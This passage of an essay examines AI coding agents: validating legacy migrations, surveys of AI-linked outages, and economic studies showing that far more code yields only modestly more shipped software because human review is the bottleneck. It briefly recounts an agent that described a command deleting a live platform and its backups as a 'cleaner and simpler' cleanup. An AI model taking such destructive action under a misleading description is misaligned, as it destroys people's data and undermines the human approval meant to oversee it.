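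A team can look for such losses by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) does this for programs moving from COBOL, a business language from around 1960, to Java. Companies often have test data for only a few common situations, so AI agents help find inputs that reach the untested code. The comparison can expose a rule missing from the new version, even if nobody remembers the rule.

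*Agentic Method* calls behaviour "broken-as-usual" when it contradicts the original definition of the product but has become part of how the system works. Reading the code isn't enough to decide what to do about such behaviour. For example, the code can show that suspended accounts get an exemption, but it may not show whether the exemption was a favour to one customer, a legal duty or a mistake. The company needs to know which before it removes the rule.

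### A survey on debugging

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that build critical software on complex codebases. Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage connected with AI coding tools in the past six months. The leaders said 35% of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the cause of a problem.

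The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo in July and August 2026, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells tools that record a running program so that engineers can replay a failure, and it specialises in bugs in old code whose authors have left (Deslandes, *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried*, 2026). Undo benefits if companies believe they don't understand their code.

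The answers are also managers' estimates, and the headline figure is less alarming than it sounds. If incidents happen independently and at the same rate everywhere, an 81% chance of at least one implies an average of about 1.7 per company in six months. That would be about one incident per 6,000 AI-written changes at a company that merged 10,000 in that time, or one per 300 at a company that merged 500. The published figures don't include the number of changes, or how many incidents these companies had before they used AI.

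The leaders estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 writing code. Stokel-Walker attributes this largely to code that teams don't understand. The survey is fair evidence that engineering leaders worry about comprehension, but it can't establish that cause, and it is poor evidence that AI has made comprehension worse. If engineers used to spend 16.9 hours debugging and 20 writing code, and AI halved the writing time, the figures would be about the same with no extra debugging.

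### Knowledge and the right to decide

The gaps in these cases have different remedies:

| What was missing | Where it could be found | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The state file listed the live platform | In the file and in Grigorev's memory | A written warning, or a check before deleting |
| The wiki page was out of date | Probably in the system itself | Regular comparison of documents with the system |
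| Purchase requests wait for approval | In the old source code | A more thorough agent, or a test of both versions |
| Whether to keep a fault that users rely on | Perhaps nowhere yet | A decision by someone who answers for the system |
| Who may delete live data | In the company's rules | A decision by the company |

Better agents and better records should shrink the gaps in the first three rows. The last two may remain, because a company can reserve a decision for people however capable its agents become. Grigorev's rule that he runs every destructive command himself would still make sense if Claude understood Terraform better than he does, just as a bank may require two signatures from employees it trusts completely. Ewerlöf's argument that a human has to answer for what an AI produces is about this kind of authority. A company could also give agents more of it, and faster competitors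 may push it to do so.

Naur thought that programmers should have the standing of engineers or lawyers, because they alone held the theory of the program. If agents can recover most of that theory, the person responsible for a system no longer has to know its code. Before running the command, Claude could have asked Grigorev whether he wanted to delete the live course platform and all its backups. A course organiser who had never programmed could have answered that question.

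But the person has to be able to trust what the agent says when it asks for approval. Claude presented the command as a "cleaner and simpler" way to remove duplicates, and an organiser with no knowledge of Terraform would have had even less reason than Grigorev to object. Terraform's own list of what it was about to delete would have been a better basis for the decision, because it doesn't depend on the agent's understanding. Without such an independent check, the person who approves a change still needs to know enough about the system to doubt the agent's description of it.

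## Why more code has not meant as much more software

If someone has to understand each change before approving it, a company can't ship software faster than its people can check it, and agents now give them far more to check. Two large studies by economists find that the extra code has led to only a little more finished software, and both attribute much of the gap to human work after the coding.

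### A hundred thousand developers on GitHub

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through the stages of making software. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves related changes together as a commit. Commits make up a pull request, and from time to time a project publishes a numbered version, called a release. The economists compared autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, with interactive agents such as Claude Code. These were the increases 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted the tool:

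| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

People often adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would include work they would have done without it. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active in the preceding weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers in 2025 used AI without leaving any public trace. In an invented example, an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9, a rise of 125%, while the matched developer goes from 4 to 4.6, a rise of 15%. The estimated effect is the difference, 110 percentage points.

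Before adoption, the two groups followed the same trend. The economists also applied the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect. Adopters of Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on any machine, made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of agents. Busy periods may therefore explain part of the measured effects, but probably not most of them.

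The 741% is an average of each developer's own percentage change, so an occasional programmer counts as much as a full-time one. It doesn't mean that the total amount of code grew more than eightfold. Commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

The figure for releases covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. For Claude Code, that was 2,800 of about 17,300 developers. The figure leaves out first releases by everyone else, which may be what agents help with most. Demirer and colleagues find the same pattern among more and less active developers, so the gap between code and releases is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It also varies by tool. Claude Code's adopters made 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent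 and Codex were close to zero. This difference could come from the tools or from the people who chose them.

### Pull requests and finished work at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Its data come from inside companies, whereas the GitHub study covers only public code. The data also include records from Jira, a program companies use to track work. A Jira issue counts as resolved once its code is in live use, so a resolved issue is closer to finished software than a pull request is.

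Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of agents by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. Suppose one firm starts in March and its pull requests rise by 30% by autumn, while those at a firm that hasn't started yet rise by 7%. The estimated effect is the difference, 23 percentage points. This is correct if the first firm's pull requests would have grown like the second's without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and small trials delay some firms much more than others, for reasons unrelated to their growth. That is plausible, but a firm that hurries agents through approval may be changing other things at the same time.

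After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are much smaller than on GitHub, partly because they include people at the firm who rarely use the agents. Resolved issues and completed projects rose so little that the increase could be chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Issues might have become bigger, which would hide an increase in output, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each one would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

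They also found that reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. This is more direct evidence of a bottleneck in review than the GitHub study, because Demirer and colleagues infer the bottleneck from the stages at which the gains shrink. Reviewers may have commented more because the code had the kinds of faults that METR's maintainers found in agents' code, or just because the changes were larger.

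Chen and Stratton detected no effect on employment. They can rule out that agents reduced firms' total staff by more than 2.9% or their number of engineers by more than 13.8%. Firms hadn't replaced engineers in large numbers by March 2026, but the study could have missed a loss of one engineer in ten.

### Why eight times the code might add only a quarter more software

Demirer and colleagues summarise the bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is very high for two brands of petrol and zero for car bodies and engines, because a spare engine is no use without a body. They estimate that it is 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. At that value, if checking code became 10% more expensive relative to producing it, a firm would raise its ratio of code to checking by only about 2.5%.

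The standard formula for combining two such inputs is

Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where X is the amount of code, L is the human work that follows, Y is finished software, and a is the weight on code. All three amounts equal 1 before agents arrive. The exponent ρ depends on the elasticity σ:

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ = (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3

Now let the weights be equal, purely for illustration, and let code grow 8.4-fold while the human work stays the same:

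Y = (0.5 × 8.4⁻³ + 0.5 × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) = (0.0008 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

So 740% more code produces only 26% more software. Even unlimited code would add almost nothing to that, because the first term is already close to zero and 0.5^(−1/3) is also 1.26. Most of the gain comes early, and doubling the code would have produced 21% more software. After that, only more human work downstream adds much. With code at 8.4 times its old level, 10% more of that work raises the total gain from 26% to 38%.

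The 26% is close to the 20% rise in releases only because of the weights chosen here. Demirer and colleagues' model applies the formula five times, once for each step from lines to releases, with a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output. They fitted it to the results for autocomplete, where it gives 9% more releases against the 10% observed. If interactive agents had only written code, the same model would give 20% more pull requests and 9% more releases. The actual increases were 65% and 20%, so these agents were probably also helping with some of the later stages.

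The evidence for an elasticity of 0.25 is thin. The economists call it suggestive, because they chose two numbers to fit five results for a tool from 2022 and assumed that every stage works the same way. Chen and Stratton's data can do little to confirm the figure. With equal weights, 30% more code gives 11% more software at an elasticity of 0.25 and 14% at 1, and Chen and Stratton's upper limit of 12% is between the two.

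In the model, anything that holds back releases also counts as a shortage of human work. If a project publishes a new version on the first of every month, agents can't raise its number of releases, however much they add to each one. That schedule would count as a bottleneck even if users were getting twice as many new features.

### Is expertise what's missing?

L in the formula stands for everything that agents don't speed up, and much of that isn't programming, so a shortage of expert programmers can't explain all of the delay. A hospital that accepts four updates a year won't get more, no matter how fast anyone writes or reviews the code. An article published by O'Reilly lists product decisions, compliance and release processes among the limits on shipping. It cites data on 28 million automated build and test runs, in which activity on unfinished changes was very high while the flow of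 changes into the main version was flat or falling.

Customers may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet new apps received about as many ratings in their first three months in 2025 as in 2024, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The economists can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have no more time to discover them. Better programmers might help if the apps are worse, but not much if people lack the time.

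They also conclude that the extra apps aren't serving neglected tastes, because most find hardly any users. That conclusion seems too strong, since the number of apps that find users can rise even as their share falls. If 14% of new apps still reached ten ratings in April 2026, that was about 14,000 apps, compared with at most 10,500 a month before the boom.

Companies may also need time to reorganise. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, suggests that engineers may be spending the time they save on extra testing or old technical debt, and that firms may be using AI mainly for low-risk work. Both explanations are plausible, though Jellyfish sells tools for finding such bottlenecks and so has an incentive to report them.

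Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on everything after it. If agents take over the writing and the engineers spend all their time on the later work, L doubles, and the formula gives 2.5 times as much software as before, instead of 1.26 times. Demirer and colleagues hold the human work fixed to keep the model simple, but acknowledge that developers would in practice shift their effort. Releases rose by only 20%, which suggests either that most developers hadn't shifted much or that the limit was something more of their time couldn't fix.

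Both studies also mostly cover older models. The developers in the GitHub study adopted their tools by December 2025, and the data in both studies end in March 2026. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. Releases lag behind code, so much of even that model's effect on releases would come after the data end.

Demirer and his co-authors expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI speeds up carrying out work, but that deciding what to do and delivering the result face obstacles to automation that better models alone won't overcome. The two views are partly compatible, because a better model could review a pull request but couldn't by itself make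 a hospital accept a fifth update.

### A company that moved review to machines

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software firm where agents took over some of the checking. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the firm gave them AI tools without spending limits. In April 2026, pull requests per active developer reached 2.1 times their earlier level. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused.

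The firm's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

These shares imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so careful human review grew little faster than the number of reviewers. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold.

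With equal weights, the formula predicts that 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers should give 1.8 times as many merged changes, but the company merged about 2.9 times as many. It exceeded the prediction by shifting some review from people to machines, so the amount of human review each change needs isn't fixed.

It is harder to say whether this was safe. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures don't count outages or code that is hard to maintain. The old human reviews may have caught little that mattered, or the harm from dropping them may not have appeared yet.

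The study gives mixed evidence on expertise. AI raised output by similar amounts for junior and senior engineers, so general experience doesn't seem to have affected how much they gained. But developers' output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Knowledge of a particular system should matter most in old code, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could also explain the difference.

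This company was unusually keen on AI, and the move to automated review is less complete elsewhere. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a September study of five coding agents on popular public projects, found that automated reviews outnumber human ones for some agents, but pull requests from GitHub's Copilot still get several human reviews each. Agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than people's, which gives some support for lighter review. But the odds that a project later reversed a change ranged from half the human level for the best agent to 1.3 times the human level for the worst, so a team that can safely skip human review with one agent may not be able to with another.

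There is less evidence on testing. According to O'Reilly's article, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June that writing tests rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security now do. Most companies had probably automated less of this work by then than her team had.

### What happens as agents take over more

As agents take over more of the work after coding, the weight on what remains falls. If they can do their share in unlimited amounts while the rest doesn't speed up at all, the formula reduces to Y = w^(−1/3), where w is the weight on the rest:

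| Weight on the work that doesn't speed up | Largest possible increase in software |
|---|---|
| 50% | 26% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 10% | 115% |
| 1% | 364% |

If review and testing make up half of the work after coding, handing them over completely moves a company from the first row to the second. Even at 10%, the company can only slightly more than double its output. A small amount of remaining work can therefore limit output a great deal, but its effect on the demand for programmers depends on what the work is. Hiring an expert programmer won't help if the remaining work is waiting for customers and regulators, but if it is deciding whether a change to a payment system is safe, the few people who can do that well will become more valuable as agents take over the rest of the work.
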